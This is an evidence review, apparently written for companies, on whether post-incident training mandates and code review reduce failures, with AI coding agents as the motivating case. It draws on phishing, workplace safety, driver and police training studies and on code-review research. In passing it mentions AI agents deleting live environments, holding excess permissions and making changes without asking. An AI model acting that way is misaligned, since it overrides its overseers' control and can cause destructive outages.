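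Of the trained employees, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of the control group. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if training has no effect, was 0.45, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Training also made no significant difference to how many people reported the email. As in California, the email mattered more than the training. Rozema and Davis graded how hard each email was to recognize as phishing, using a scale from the US standards agency NIST, and the click rate rose from 7.0% for easy emails to 15.0% for hard ones.

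The study's title overstates its results. The control group had only 462 people, because the company needed nearly everyone to take the course for legal reasons. The margin of error on the difference therefore runs from about 2 points in favour of training to about 3.5 points against it. That range includes the 1.7-point benefit found at UC San Diego Health. The study is good evidence against a large effect but almost no evidence for or against a small one.

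Rozema and Davis also report one result that favours training. Compared with its effect on easy emails, training reduced clicks on hard ones by more than nine percentage points. They do not count this difference as significant, although its p-value of 0.014 would normally qualify. The result may well be due to chance, because the 462 untrained people were spread over three levels of difficulty.

An earlier poster by the same team shows how easily chance can mislead. In *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), based on about 4,000 employees of an American financial technology company, Rozema and Davis wrote that "Training has an impact!" and that interactive training had raised reporting by 37% over the control group. In the later, larger study, 9.9% of people with interactive training reported the email, compared with 8.9% of the control group, a relative increase of 11% that was not significant.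 If the control group was as small a share of the 4,000 as it was in the later study, it had about 150 members, of whom perhaps 13 reported the email. Four or five more reports from them would have removed the effect. A company that tests a mandate on a few dozen engineers should expect chance to produce swings at least as large.

Training seems to change what people know more reliably than what they do. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined 69 studies of cybersecurity training and measured its effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people normally differ. Training improved knowledge, attitudes and other predictors of behaviour by about 1.0, a large effect. It improved behaviour by about 0.4, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to 0.8. A quiz at the end of an agent-safety course would therefore be a poor test of whether engineers will work differently.

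### What happens when people have to finish the training

Training might work if employees could not close the page. The strongest evidence comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 1,300 employees in 20 companies belonging to one European group. In 2024, the employees received more than 13,000 test emails, and anyone who fell for one had to complete a short training module before resuming normal work. In January, before the training began, employees fell for 8.5% of the test emails. The rate roughly halved within six months and averaged 4.2% in the last quarter.

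This is a large improvement, and it followed mandatory training, unlike the voluntary pages. The researchers divided employees into 30 random groups to spread out the emails, but every group was under the same training programme, so we can't know how the rate would have changed without it. The baseline is also a single month, so some of the improvement may be regression to the mean.

The mix of emails is a bigger problem. The researchers used 31 emails, with success rates from 0% to 36%, and no employee received the same one twice. Some emails went to a single group and others to as many as 24. Among recipients, 10.8% fell for a request to update personal details, which went to 23 groups, but only 1.8% fell for a notice about a Google Drive file, which went to 24. If more emails of the first kind went out in January and more of the second in autumn, that could account for much of the decline.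 Tóth and colleagues report that emails appealing to fear, curiosity and other emotions all lost effectiveness at a similar rate, but this is weak evidence against that explanation, because the success rates of emails that appealed to curiosity, alone or in combination, ranged from 0% to 36%.

Other things also changed during the year. The lowest rate, 2.8%, came in August, when most staff were on holiday and left many emails unread. New employees arrived in two waves, and during these periods they made up less than a tenth of the workforce but about a quarter of the people fooled. The training may have protected their colleagues, or newcomers may not yet know what a normal company email looks like.

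Tóth and colleagues also emphasise that about 70% of the people who fell for one email never fell for another, and they describe these employees as 70% less likely to repeat the mistake. The second statement does not follow from the first, because many people would not have repeated the mistake anyway. In the 2021 trial by Lain and colleagues, 69% of those who clicked once did not click again, although half of the staff received no training and the half who received it did worse. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* found that repeated campaigns at six institutions were associated with lower odds of clicking across 2.9 million emails, but the same kind of doubt applies to this older finding.

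There is little controlled evidence on compulsory training. In their 2024 trial, Lain and colleagues found no significant benefit from making people train after a second failure. But based on the published percentages, only about 20 people in the compulsory training group failed at least twice. Two of them fell for all three emails, compared with 10 of the 30 or 40 people in the control group who failed at least twice. These numbers are far too small to show whether compulsory training works.

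Another study, which Ho and colleagues summarise, looked at hospital employees who had to take an intensive course after failing at least five phishing tests in two years. After the course, they still failed more often than their colleagues. But this compares the most susceptible employees with everyone else, so the course could have helped them a good deal and still left them worse than average.

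The benefit of compulsory training after a mistake is therefore unproven. Employees at UC San Diego Health had to complete an annual course, and it made no visible difference, which is a reason for caution. Requiring a course can ensure that people see the material, but they may still click through it without paying attention.

### When failing decides who gets trained

Most organisations show the training page to every employee who clicks on a test email and to nobody else. The trained employees have therefore all made a mistake, so comparing them with the rest mixes up the effect of the training with the reasons they needed it. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem with 192,840 records from an American university, covering 19,341 staff and 17 rounds of test emails between 2016 and 2020.

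People who clicked on one test and saw the training page clicked on the next test 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who had not clicked. But people who click once are more likely to be people who click often, for instance because their jobs involve opening many unfamiliar emails or because they are always in a hurry. The difference therefore doesn't show that the training raised the risk.

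Hydari and colleagues made two corrections. The first accounts for each employee's past record. For every test, they made two estimates of how likely the employee was to click. One used only background facts, such as the employee's job, and the other also used the employee's earlier clicks and reports. They then gave each record a weight based on the ratio of the two estimates.

Suppose people in a certain job click on 10% of tests, but one employee's record suggests a 40% chance. If that employee clicks, the record counts for 10 ÷ 40, or a quarter of a normal one. If the employee does not click, it counts for 90 ÷ 60, or one and a half. An unsurprising click thus counts for less and a surprising escape for more. After the weighting, people with bad records are no more common among those who clicked than among those who did not. (In the study, the weights build up over all of a person's tests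 so far.)

The second correction adjusts for lasting differences between people that the background facts do not capture. The researchers controlled for whether a person had clicked on the first test, along with their department, type of job and the kinds of test they had received. Someone who falls for the first email, before any training, is probably more susceptible in general, so comparing people with the same result on the first test removes part of that difference.

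The estimated effect of clicking and seeing the page on the chance of clicking next time depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Change in the chance of clicking on the next test |
|---|---|
| No correction for either problem | +11.6 points |
| Correction for past record only | +9.8 points |
| Correction for lasting differences only | +1.4 points |
| Both corrections | +7.1 points |
| Each person compared with their own average | −8.8 points |

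Using both corrections gives a larger figure than using the second alone because the two estimates come from different models. The model behind the 1.4-point estimate also accounts for unmeasured differences in risk between employees, and standard software cannot combine that adjustment with the weights. Hydari and colleagues therefore treat 1.4 and 7.1 points as the lower and upper ends of a plausible range. If the lower figure is right, nearly nine-tenths of the apparent tendency to repeat the mistake reflects what employees were already like.

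The last row is the most likely to mislead a manager because it makes the training look successful. Suppose someone takes ten tests and clicks the link in one. Their average click rate is 10%, but their rate on each of the other nine tests, including the one after the click, is 0%. Comparing people with their own average therefore tends to show improvement after a mistake, even if the training had no effect.

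Even the corrected figures do not isolate the effect of the training page. Every employee who clicked also saw it, so the estimates combine the effects of the click and the page. The page helped if clicking without feedback would have raised the later risk by more. Only a comparison with people who clicked but saw no training can settle that, so the randomised trials in California and Switzerland are better evidence on whether training works.

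The university data suggest what a better training page might contain. When the page had none of the features that the researchers coded, a click raised the chance of another click by about 6.2 percentage points. The increase was about 1.3 points when the page explained the emotions or mental shortcuts that the email had exploited, and close to zero when it also urged people to report suspicious messages. Pages that marked the warning signs in the email, a popular design, seemed to do slightly worse than pages that did not.

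People who spent at least 20 seconds on the page were a little more likely to click again than people who left within 10. Hydari and colleagues suspect that people learn clicking is harmless when it leads to a friendly page and no consequences. Another possible explanation is that people who were more easily fooled by the email were also more inclined to read the page.

The university did not assign the pages at random, so these findings on design are weaker than they look. Each page was paired with one email, and there were only 17 pairs. The pages that explained emotions and shortcuts always followed emails that appealed to curiosity, and people who fell for those emails were less likely to click again anyway. UC San Diego Health assigned designs at random and found that they made little difference, with click rates for all four types of page between 11.9% and 12.2% when averaged over the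 ten emails. That trial varied only whether the page was interactive and whether it discussed the email in question, so a page that explains why the person was fooled and tells them exactly what to do next time is still worth testing in a randomised trial.

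## Training and retraining in dangerous work

Some studies of training in factories, in hospitals, on farms and on the roads have counted the injuries and crashes that training should prevent, not only risky acts such as clicks. Training tends to change how people work more than how often they get hurt.

### Safer habits, but about as many injuries

Robson, Stephenson and colleagues (2012), in *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training*, collected 22 randomised trials published between 1996 and 2007. The courses dealt with hazards such as bad office posture, heavy lifting, noise, pesticides and infected blood. The reviewers looked separately at workers' knowledge, their attitudes and beliefs, their behaviour on the job, and their health (injuries, illnesses and symptoms). For each outcome, they discarded the weakest trials and took the median effect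 of the rest, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Trials that counted | Median effect | Evidence that training works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 2 | 2.52 | Insufficient |
| Attitudes and beliefs | 1 | 0.84 | Insufficient |
| Behaviour on the job | 6 | 1.09 | Strong |
| Health | 5 | −0.04 | Insufficient |

The evidence on knowledge and attitudes was "insufficient" because too few good trials had measured the effects, though the effects were large. The evidence on health was also "insufficient", even though there were enough trials, because they showed no consistent benefit.

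An effect of 1.09 on behaviour means that the average trained worker did better than roughly 86% of untrained ones. That figure probably overstates the benefit of the courses. Six of the 13 results behind it come from one Swedish trial of office staff, who reported their own behaviour in questionnaires. Their aches and pains did not improve and may have worsened. Robson and colleagues still rated the evidence "strong" when they counted each trial only once, so the improvement in behaviour does not depend on that trial alone, though its size is less certain.

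A Danish trial with nurses, cleaners and kitchen staff in care homes shows the same gap on a smaller scale. Training improved the way they protected their skin by 0.42 standard deviations, but when clinicians examined them five months later, their skin was healthier by only 0.05 standard deviations.

Injuries are rare, so some of these trials could have missed a real benefit. In another Danish trial, farmers had a half-day safety check of their farm and then a one-day course, where they met farmers who had been in accidents. They worked more safely afterwards. The estimated effect on injuries was 0.06, with a margin of error from about −0.2 to 0.3, so a worthwhile improvement is still possible. The habits that improved may also not have been the ones causing most of the injuries. A course on AI agents could fail in the same way if engineers learned to read an agent's code more carefully but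 most outages came from its permissions.

### Hands-on practice against lectures

The courses may have been badly taught. Burke, Sarpy and colleagues (2006), in *Relative effectiveness of worker safety and health training methods*, combined 95 studies with almost 21,000 participants and sorted the training by how much learners had to do, from lectures, videos and pamphlets at the bottom to hands-on practice at the top. They concluded that the most engaging methods were about three times as effective as the least engaging, according to the summary in *Development and Initial Validation of the Safety Training Engagement Scale (STE-S)*.

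Burke and colleagues compared the average result of all the hands-on courses with the average for all the lectures, but the two groups of courses took place in different workplaces and dealt with different dangers, which weakens the comparison. Robson and colleagues point out that when the analysis includes only studies with a comparison group, the effect on accidents and illness shrinks to 0.25 and appears only for the most engaging courses.

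Robson and colleagues instead looked for trials that directly compared a more engaging course with a less engaging one. In the three trials of good enough quality that measured behaviour, the median advantage of the more engaging course was only 0.06. But all three used a single session, which in two of them lasted less than an hour. In one trial with a health outcome, the advantage was much larger, at 0.60. German nursing students who had seven sessions on skin care over three years, including group exercises and individual feedback, had healthier skin than students who had received an information sheet. That trial varied both the amount of training and the method, so it can't show which mattered.

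A larger analysis may explain part of the disagreement. It covered 113 studies and 24,694 workers in 16 countries, according to Medical Xpress (2011), and graded each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone. Hands-on training was considerably better than lectures for hazards that could kill or seriously injure. Burke (2011) reports that the two were about equally effective for less severe hazards, and suggests that practice makes people feel an appropriate dread of serious dangers. The advantage was in what workers learned and how safely they performed, which does not establish that they had fewer injuries, and the analysis still compared courses from different workplaces.

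If the pattern is real, practice is probably better training for the most destructive things an agent can do, such as deleting a live database, and a video is probably enough for the rest. But an outage at a shopping site doesn't kill anyone, so engineers may not feel much dread in either case.

### Sending bad drivers on a course

Courses for problem drivers resemble a post-incident mandate more closely, because drivers are sent on them after an offence or a crash. According to a National Safety Council report, for example, Massachusetts requires retraining for drivers who have had three incidents that carry a surcharge within two years, and suspends the licence of anyone who does not finish the course within 90 days. Regression to the mean would make such a scheme look more effective than it is, but researchers have run randomised trials of similar programmes since the 1960s, and these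 control for that effect.

*Problem driver remediation* (Masten and Peck, 2004) combined 35 sound studies of 106 programmes, which ranged from warning letters to loss of the licence but excluded programmes for drunk drivers. *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes* (Ker, Roberts and colleagues, 2008) was limited to randomised trials of driver education. It included 24 trials, of which 20 dealt with drivers who had a bad record.

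| Programme | Change in crashes | Change in offences | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programmes for problem drivers | −6% | −8% | Masten and Peck |
| Suspending or revoking the licence | −17% | −21% | Masten and Peck |
| Education for licensed drivers | −2% | −4% | Ker and colleagues |

Even suspension has only a small effect on crashes, at 0.11 standard deviations, and the average for all programmes is 0.03. Educational material had no detectable effect on drivers' crashes or offences, and court-ordered traffic school had none on crashes. Warning letters reduced both crashes and offences, which fits the finding from the phishing trials that a stern reminder can work as well as a lesson.

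The estimate for education is unusually precise, with a margin of error from a 4% fall in crashes to a 1% rise, because the trials included more than 300,000 drivers. For crashes that injured someone, which only four trials reported, the estimate was a 12% rise, with a margin of error that included a 12% fall. Even the 4% fall in offences may not be real, since many of the trials were of poor quality and researchers seem to have published favourable results more readily. Courses by post, in groups and one to one did about equally well.

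The drug company AstraZeneca commissioned the review after putting its sales staff through driver education. In 2002 its 26,000 representatives had 111 crashes. If the course prevented 2% of crashes, that would be about two a year.

Suspending licences works much better, but Masten and Peck caution that much or all of the effect may come from people driving less, or more carefully, while suspended. Withdrawing an engineer's access to agents would reduce that engineer's failures in the same way.

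Programmes that reduced offences more also tended to reduce crashes more, but the correlation was only 0.30, where 1 would be a perfect match. Masten and Peck considered this too weak to predict the fall in crashes from the fall in offences. A company whose engineers break fewer rules after a course should be just as cautious about predicting fewer outages.

### The Louisville police trial

The best evidence in favour of training comes from policing. Between February and November 2019, the police department in Louisville, Kentucky, trained 1,049 officers in de-escalation, which means calming an encounter so that it can end with as little force as possible. The Police Executive Research Forum, an American policing organisation, developed the course, known as ICAT, for encounters with people who are behaving erratically and do not have a gun.

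*Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-Escalation Training*, a summary from the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions, describes a course that officers took over two eight-hour days. They learned a five-step method for making decisions and how to recognise, listen to and talk to someone in crisis. They also learned to pause and agree a plan with colleagues, and to keep enough distance to have time to react. The course included lectures, videos and acted-out scenarios. Officers took it with others from their own division, often including a supervisor.

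In *Examining the Impact of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-escalation Training*, Engel, Corsaro and colleagues (2020) had police patrol divisions take the course in three groups, in random order, so that divisions still waiting could serve as the comparison. They counted the people against whom officers used force from January 2018 to April 2020. Training was associated with a 28% fall in that number. Injuries to citizens fell by 26% and injuries to officers by 36%.

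The published standard errors imply a range of 8% to 44% for the fall in the use of force. For officers' injuries, the range is from a 60% fall to a 1% rise, so the result is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard, although the evaluators describe it as significant.

The main complication is that arrests also fell, by 11.5%, as the training spread, and officers rarely use force without making an arrest. Force per arrest fell by 19% ((1 − 0.281) ÷ (1 − 0.115) = 0.81), though a rough margin of error runs from a 37% fall to a 5% rise. If officers made fewer arrests because they had talked people down, this figure understates the training's benefit.

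During the trial, the department also restricted traffic stops from August 2019 and rewrote its use-of-force policy that October. Comparing trained with untrained divisions removes the effect of a change that reaches the whole city at once, but no untrained divisions were left after November. The last two months of data also overlap with the start of the pandemic. The statistical model allowed for "monthly and annual" effects. If that means one effect for each month of the year and one for each year, rather than a separate effect for each month of the trial, the model would only partly remove the effect of a policy change in the middle of 2019.

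The trial also had a small effective sample. It involved 1,049 officers, but the evaluators randomised by division and analysed only eight divisions. Use of force fell in six and rose in two. With so few units, the usual standard errors tend to be too small. The counts came from the department's own reports, so changes in reporting could have affected them.

CrimeSolutions rates the course "Effective" based on this trial. One trial in eight divisions doesn't justify that much confidence, but later trials give the rating some support.

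Engel, Corsaro and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training*, repeated the study in Indianapolis. A shortage of officers had led the department there to cut the course to eight hours and drop the acted scenarios. Use of force fell by 19.6% in the first year. Arrests also fell, by 15.3%, and the evaluators estimated that the course itself reduced force by between 5.0% and 19.6%. The lower figure is comparable to the 19% for Louisville, which is also calculated per arrest. The effect may have been smaller in Indianapolis because officers didn't practice with acted scenarios, but they had also been taught de-escalation in earlier courses and so had less to learn.

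Sanders and colleagues (2025) studied 1,843 police officers in Avon and Somerset, England, who were trained in an order that depended on when their compulsory refresher was due. *Training Changed. Force Dropped. No Added Risk to Officers*, a summary of the study, describes 12 hours of training built around role play, with officers taking turns as the officer, the member of the public and an observer. After the training, officers were 8% to 11% less likely to use force in a given week, and injuries to the public fell by about a third, while arrests stayed stable.

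A trial in Virginia Beach randomly assigned individual officers to de-escalation training, and researchers watched hundreds of hours of body-camera footage. Justin Nix, a co-author of the study, reports in *Does De-Escalation Training Actually Reduce Police Use of Force?* that trained officers communicated better but used force as often as the others. Force is rare, and untrained officers who worked alongside trained ones may have picked up some of their habits, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. If there was no effect to miss, the trial shows the same gap between behaviour and harm that Robson and colleagues found.

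### Four conditions for training to work

Comparing these studies suggests that training is most likely to help under four conditions: people practise a skill, they practise it on their actual task, they repeat the practice, and their earlier mistakes came from not knowing how to do better. No trial varied all four, so the evidence for each is indirect.

Training that includes practice has the most support. The Louisville and the Avon and Somerset courses both used acted scenarios. An unconscious bias course for New York police, evaluated in a similar staggered trial, produced no significant change in stops, arrests, use of force or racial disparities, according to Engel's slides for the National Institute of Statistical Sciences. Such a course is mainly about attitudes, which are harder to rehearse. But supermarket workers who had 15 minutes of hands-on training with box cutters had almost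 as many injuries over the next year as workers who had none, though that trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

Training on the actual task probably matters too. The English scenarios came from ordinary police work, such as street fights, domestic incidents and searches. In a Canadian trial, clerical staff examined their own workstations during the course, and observers later saw modest improvements of about 0.2 to 0.3. Drivers who only received leaflets did not improve. The results of one-to-one sessions for drivers are harder to explain, because instructors could adapt the sessions to each driver, yet they did no better than courses by post.

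The evidence for repeating training is mixed. The German nursing students had seven sessions and clearly benefited. But in Indianapolis, officers used less force for at least 18 months after a one-day course, even though many of their attitudes had reverted within about four months and few supervisors reinforced the lessons often. The officers may have kept practicing at work. Asked about a recent encounter with someone in crisis, 82% said they had used the communication skills often or frequently. By contrast, an engineer who supervises an AI agent gets into the habit of approving its actions, because nearly every action it proposes is harmless.

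Lack of know-how is the most plausible of the four conditions and the least tested. People who lose points for speeding generally know the limit, which would explain why lessons do so little for them. In Indianapolis, where the effect was smaller than in Louisville, fewer than half of the officers said the course had taught them anything new. The Louisville result is harder to explain this way, because officers there were already confident about handling people in crisis and the course didn't make them more confident, though they may have been less skilled than they thought.

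### Which agent-related failures training could prevent

Misreading what a command will delete fits all four conditions. An agent might propose to remove a test database when a setting on the engineer's laptop makes the command point to the live one. The engineer has the information on the screen and time to read it, and lacks only the ability to see what it means. Alexey Grigorev lost his course website in roughly this way. A company could give engineers a disposable copy of a real system and a list of commands from an agent, ask them to predict what each would destroy, and then run the commands. Repeating the exercise every month or two with new commands would cost little. Engineers could also practise restoring lost data on the same copy, which would shorten an outage but not prevent a deletion.

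The excess permission behind the Cost Explorer disruption and the outdated wiki page behind the March incident are different, because neither was mainly a lack of skill. And when an agent makes a change without asking, nobody has a chance to apply their training.

Approving a dangerous command in a hurry is closer to speeding than to a lack of skill, because the engineer would have understood the command with another minute to think. The results for drivers are therefore a better guide to this failure than the results for the police, and they suggest that a course would achieve very little.

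A company can often tell these cases apart after an incident by showing the same screen to several engineers who have not heard what happened, giving them plenty of time, and asking what the command will do. If most of them see the danger, the original mistake was probably one of attention. If only the experts see it, a practical course is worth trying. If even the experts miss it, the screen lacked the necessary information, and the company should change the system before it trains anybody.

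## Reviewing code before it is released

The other common remedy is to add code review, which researchers have studied extensively because programmers have checked each other's code for decades. Nearly all of this research concerns code that people wrote, and most of it predates AI agents.

### From submission to approval

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, trace the practice to 1976, when Fagan described formal inspections in which a group went through a program line by line in long meetings. Modern review is quicker and less formal. The routine for Google's Chrome browser is typical, judging by the description that Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) give in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*

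The author submits a change and invites one or more reviewers. A reviewer opens the "diff", which marks the lines the author added or removed, and either proposes improvements or approves the change by replying "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). The author answers the comments or submits a new version, which starts another round. When the reviewers are satisfied, the author can merge the change into the shared code.

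The software keeps a record of who approved what. It can't tell whether a reviewer studied every line or glanced at the first screen.

### How many faults get through

The escape rate is the share of faults that pass through a check unnoticed. For code review it depends on two things:

escape rate = 1 − (share of changes really examined × share of faults found in them)

If reviewers actually examine 90% of changes and find 60% of the faults in those, they catch 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of all faults and miss 46%. A mandate directly affects the share of changes examined, because a company can order people to look at every change but can't order them to notice what is wrong. The invented figures below show how much that matters.

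| Situation | Changes examined | Faults found in them | Faults that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mandate | 90% | 60% | 46% |
| Every change examined, with the same care | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Every change examined, with less care | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| No mandate, but better reviewing | 90% | 80% | 28% |

A company that already reviews most of its changes therefore has little to gain from making review compulsory. It can even end up worse off, because the extra reviews take time. In this example, the mandate does harm if it pushes the share of faults found below 54%. A company that had reviewed only a fifth of its changes would gain far more, with the share of faults that escape falling from 88% to 40%.

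Reviewers can also approve a change without really examining it. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites an estimate that 14% of reviews are shallow. If that rate held everywhere, a rule that got every change approved would still leave only 86% really examined. At 60% detection, about 48% of faults would escape, which is slightly worse than the starting point in the table.

The formula assumes that faults are spread evenly over the changes. If reviewers skip the long and difficult ones, as tired people might, the 10% they don't examine could contain 30% of the faults. The escape rate would then be 58%, not 46%.

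Review also depends on somebody fixing what the reviewer finds. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology startup that made approval mandatory for every account. An engineer there approved two changes on the condition that the author first fix a misleading figure, but the platform recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes went through without the fix. Reviewers asked for revisions on 5.2% of changes under the rule, up from 2.7% before it. They may have been reading more closely, but the numbers are small enough that chance could explain the rise, and AI agents had built many of the changes.

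### What reviewers notice

Bacchelli and Bird studied review at Microsoft by watching and interviewing 17 developers, surveying 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorting 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the most common main reason for reviewing code, named by 44% of managers and 44% of programmers. But only 14% of the comments were about defects, while 29% suggested improvements such as clearer names or the removal of unused code. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 were about logical errors, mostly simple ones, and five were about security.

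The main reason seems to be that reviewers struggle to understand the change. Programmers said finding defects required more understanding than anything else they hoped to get from a review, and 91% said unfamiliar files took them longer to review. A reviewer who doesn't know the code can still comment on its layout. One senior developer had often seen colleagues discuss formatting and miss security problems in the same change.

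Mäntylä and Lassenius reached a similar result. According to *Does Order Matter?* (2026), about 75% of the defects that reviewers found in their study made the code harder to maintain without affecting what it did. The other quarter were functional defects, which can cause outages. Cleaner code may prevent some failures years later, but a company that orders reviews after an outage needs reviewers to find functional defects now.

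These proportions are easy to misread. If a program has few functional defects, reviewers could catch all of them and still spend most of their comments on style. To judge detection, researchers need to know what reviewers missed. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, in which 54% of reviews failed to identify bugs in changes that went on to be approved. (This counts reviews and not faults, so it isn't an escape rate.)

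Programmers have more faith in review. *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) surveyed people who write research software, and 85% agreed that review reduces bugs. They may be right, since review can reduce bugs even if it misses half of them. By contrast, *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for handing review to coding agents, partly by citing a Microsoft study's conclusion that reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic.

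Recent papers mostly repeat the older proportions without remeasuring them. An exception is *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which tracked reviews from early 2024 onwards and found that human reviewers were leaving fewer comments per thousand lines of code. Reviewers may be reading less closely, or the code may have become longer without containing more to object to. Either way, the 2013 figures probably overstate how much attention a change gets today.

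### Whether well-reviewed code fails less

If review prevents failures, the least-reviewed parts of a program should have more defects after release. McIntosh and colleagues tested this on open-source projects, including Qt, a toolkit for building applications. They measured review coverage, the share of changes that were reviewed, and participation, for instance whether reviewers discussed a change or only its author approved it. Parts with low coverage and participation tended to have more defects after release.

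Krutauz and colleagues repeated the analysis on the same Qt data, then extended it to Chrome, and could not confirm the result. For one Qt release, a statistical model explained 62% of the variation in defects between parts of the program with the review measures and 61% without them. The review measures that seemed to matter changed from release to release and depended on which other variables the researchers kept in the model. McIntosh, with whom they discussed this, thought that review measures were unlikely to explain more than traditional ones do.

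The traditional measures that still predicted defects were how much the code had changed and how many defects it had had before. Changes that nobody discussed tended to be in files with a history of defects. McIntosh's model for Qt did not include earlier defects, so some of the defects it linked to weak review may have occurred in those files anyway.

But if careless reviewing caused the earlier defects, adjusting for history hides part of the harm it did. Chrome also requires a review of every change, so we can't tell from its records what would happen without one. The replication is a good reason to doubt that a little more discussion or one more reviewer makes much difference, but a much weaker reason to doubt that introducing review where there was none would help.

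Studies of security problems have had broadly similar results. *SeRe* (2026) describes Thompson and Wagner's analysis of 3,126 open-source projects, in which projects with more thorough reviews had fewer vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit), but the number of reviewers had little effect. Projects that review code thoroughly are probably careful in other ways too, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the finding matters for mandates, because it is easier to require a second reviewer's approval than a thorough review.

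The circumstances of a review also affect what it catches. Paul and colleagues compared 516 reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. Longer reviews were more likely to catch the defect, and reviews of changes that touched more directories were less likely to, according to *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024). The 374 can include only reviews whose missed defect was discovered later, so the two numbers do not give a detection rate. *Does Order Matter?* cites evidence that reviewers pay less attention to the later parts of a change and review large changes less effectively. A company could therefore limit the size of changes, which may improve detection more than adding a reviewer.

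### Telling reviewers what to look for

In an experiment, researchers can measure how often reviewers find faults by placing a known number of harmless ones, called seeded faults, in the work.

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz et al., 2021) reports an experiment with 146 participants, most of them working developers. Each reviewed about 140 lines of code for managing staff holidays, without knowing that the study was about security. One group's code was open to SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for ordinary text. The other group's code had a more obscure flaw that users could exploit, which was that it accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense. Both flaws came from the same mistake of failing to check what users typed, but 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) found the SQL injection flaw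 and only 14 of 66 (21%) found the other.

The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 found the SQL injection and seven found the other flaw. Even after the warning, 60 people, or 41% of the total, missed the vulnerability.

A second look might have helped without any warning, so this design can't isolate the warning's effect. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, ran a better test. They assigned 150 participants to four groups before the review began and gave them all the same 160 lines of code with two flaws. The code wrote users' passwords into an error log and protected stored passwords with MD5, which attackers can break.

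| What reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| A request to look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The request and a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The request and a 7-item checklist written for this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The request made a large difference, and the checklists had no additional effect that a study of this size could detect. Instructed reviewers had eight times the odds of finding a vulnerability, which is not the same as being eight times more likely to find one, as Braz and colleagues put it. The share of reviewers who found the MD5 flaw roughly tripled, and the share who found the log flaw rose from almost none to nearly half.

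Many of the uninstructed reviewers said they had been focusing on something else, such as whether the code was readable. The only one who spotted the log flaw worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about that mistake. This is a single case, but it resembles the phishing trials, where a reminder helped as much as a lesson.

Under the escape-rate formula, these results imply that telling reviewers what to look for can reduce escapes more than having them review more changes. If reviewers examine every change without such instructions and find 21% of flaws like the MD5 one, 79% escape. If they examine only half the changes but are told what to look for, they find 61% of the flaws in that half, and about 70% escape overall. A mandate that requires only a second approval may therefore catch fewer flaws than one that covers fewer changes but requires reviewers to ask what each change could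 delete.

The real gain would probably be smaller. The participants were volunteers, and 357 of the 522 people who opened the experiment dropped out before the end. Those who stayed reviewed only one change, which contained two flaws. An engineer who sees the same request on every change for a year, and rarely finds a flaw, may stop noticing the request. Asking people to look for one kind of flaw could also distract them from others. The 2022 experiment did not measure this, but in the 2021 experiment, almost half of the participants missed an ordinary bug in the first review, and none of them found it when they looked again for a vulnerability.

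Even instructed reviewers missed the log flaw more than half the time. Braz and colleagues report that an earlier study by Edmundson and colleagues concluded that manual review could be impractical, because several people may have to inspect the same code to find one vulnerability. A second reviewer adds less if both reviewers tend to miss the same flaws.

In the Cost Explorer case, the deletion of a live environment resembles the famous flaw, and the overly broad role resembles the obscure one.

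### Approval from outside the team

The reviewers discussed so far were mostly colleagues who worked on the same software. Some companies also require approval from a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee that decides whether changes from many teams can go ahead. Board members often know little about the code, so the evidence on peer review does not apply to them.

The best-known findings come from DORA, a Google Cloud research group that surveys software professionals. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* sorted respondents' teams into four performance levels, based on how often they released software, how long a change took to reach users, what share of changes caused failures, and how quickly the teams recovered from failures. Respondents whose organisations required outside approval for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group.

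That figure sounds worse for outside approval than it is. Three of the four measures concern speed, and waiting for a board makes a team slower almost by definition. A mandate's purpose is to reduce failures, so the more relevant result is that DORA found no evidence of a lower failure rate where approval was more formal. (One sentence in the report describes heavyweight approval as "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would mean fewer failures. This looks like a slip. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes a 2018 book based on DORA's earlier surveys, which found no correlation.)

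DORA also tested whether approval might backfire by slowing down releases, which would lead teams to save up changes and release them in larger batches that are more likely to go wrong. The survey data supported this explanation, which also fits the evidence that reviewers do worse on large changes. That evidence suggests that a rule meant to raise the first share in the escape-rate formula could lower the second.

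The survey's design limits what we can conclude from this finding. DORA recruited almost 1,000 respondents by advertising on mailing lists and social media and asking people to pass the survey on, so they probably came mainly from organisations already interested in DORA's preferred way of working. Respondents estimated their own failure rates, and only once, so the data cannot show whether a team's failures rose or fell after it got a board. The link between change approval and performance also met a weaker standard of statistical significance than most of the report's other results.

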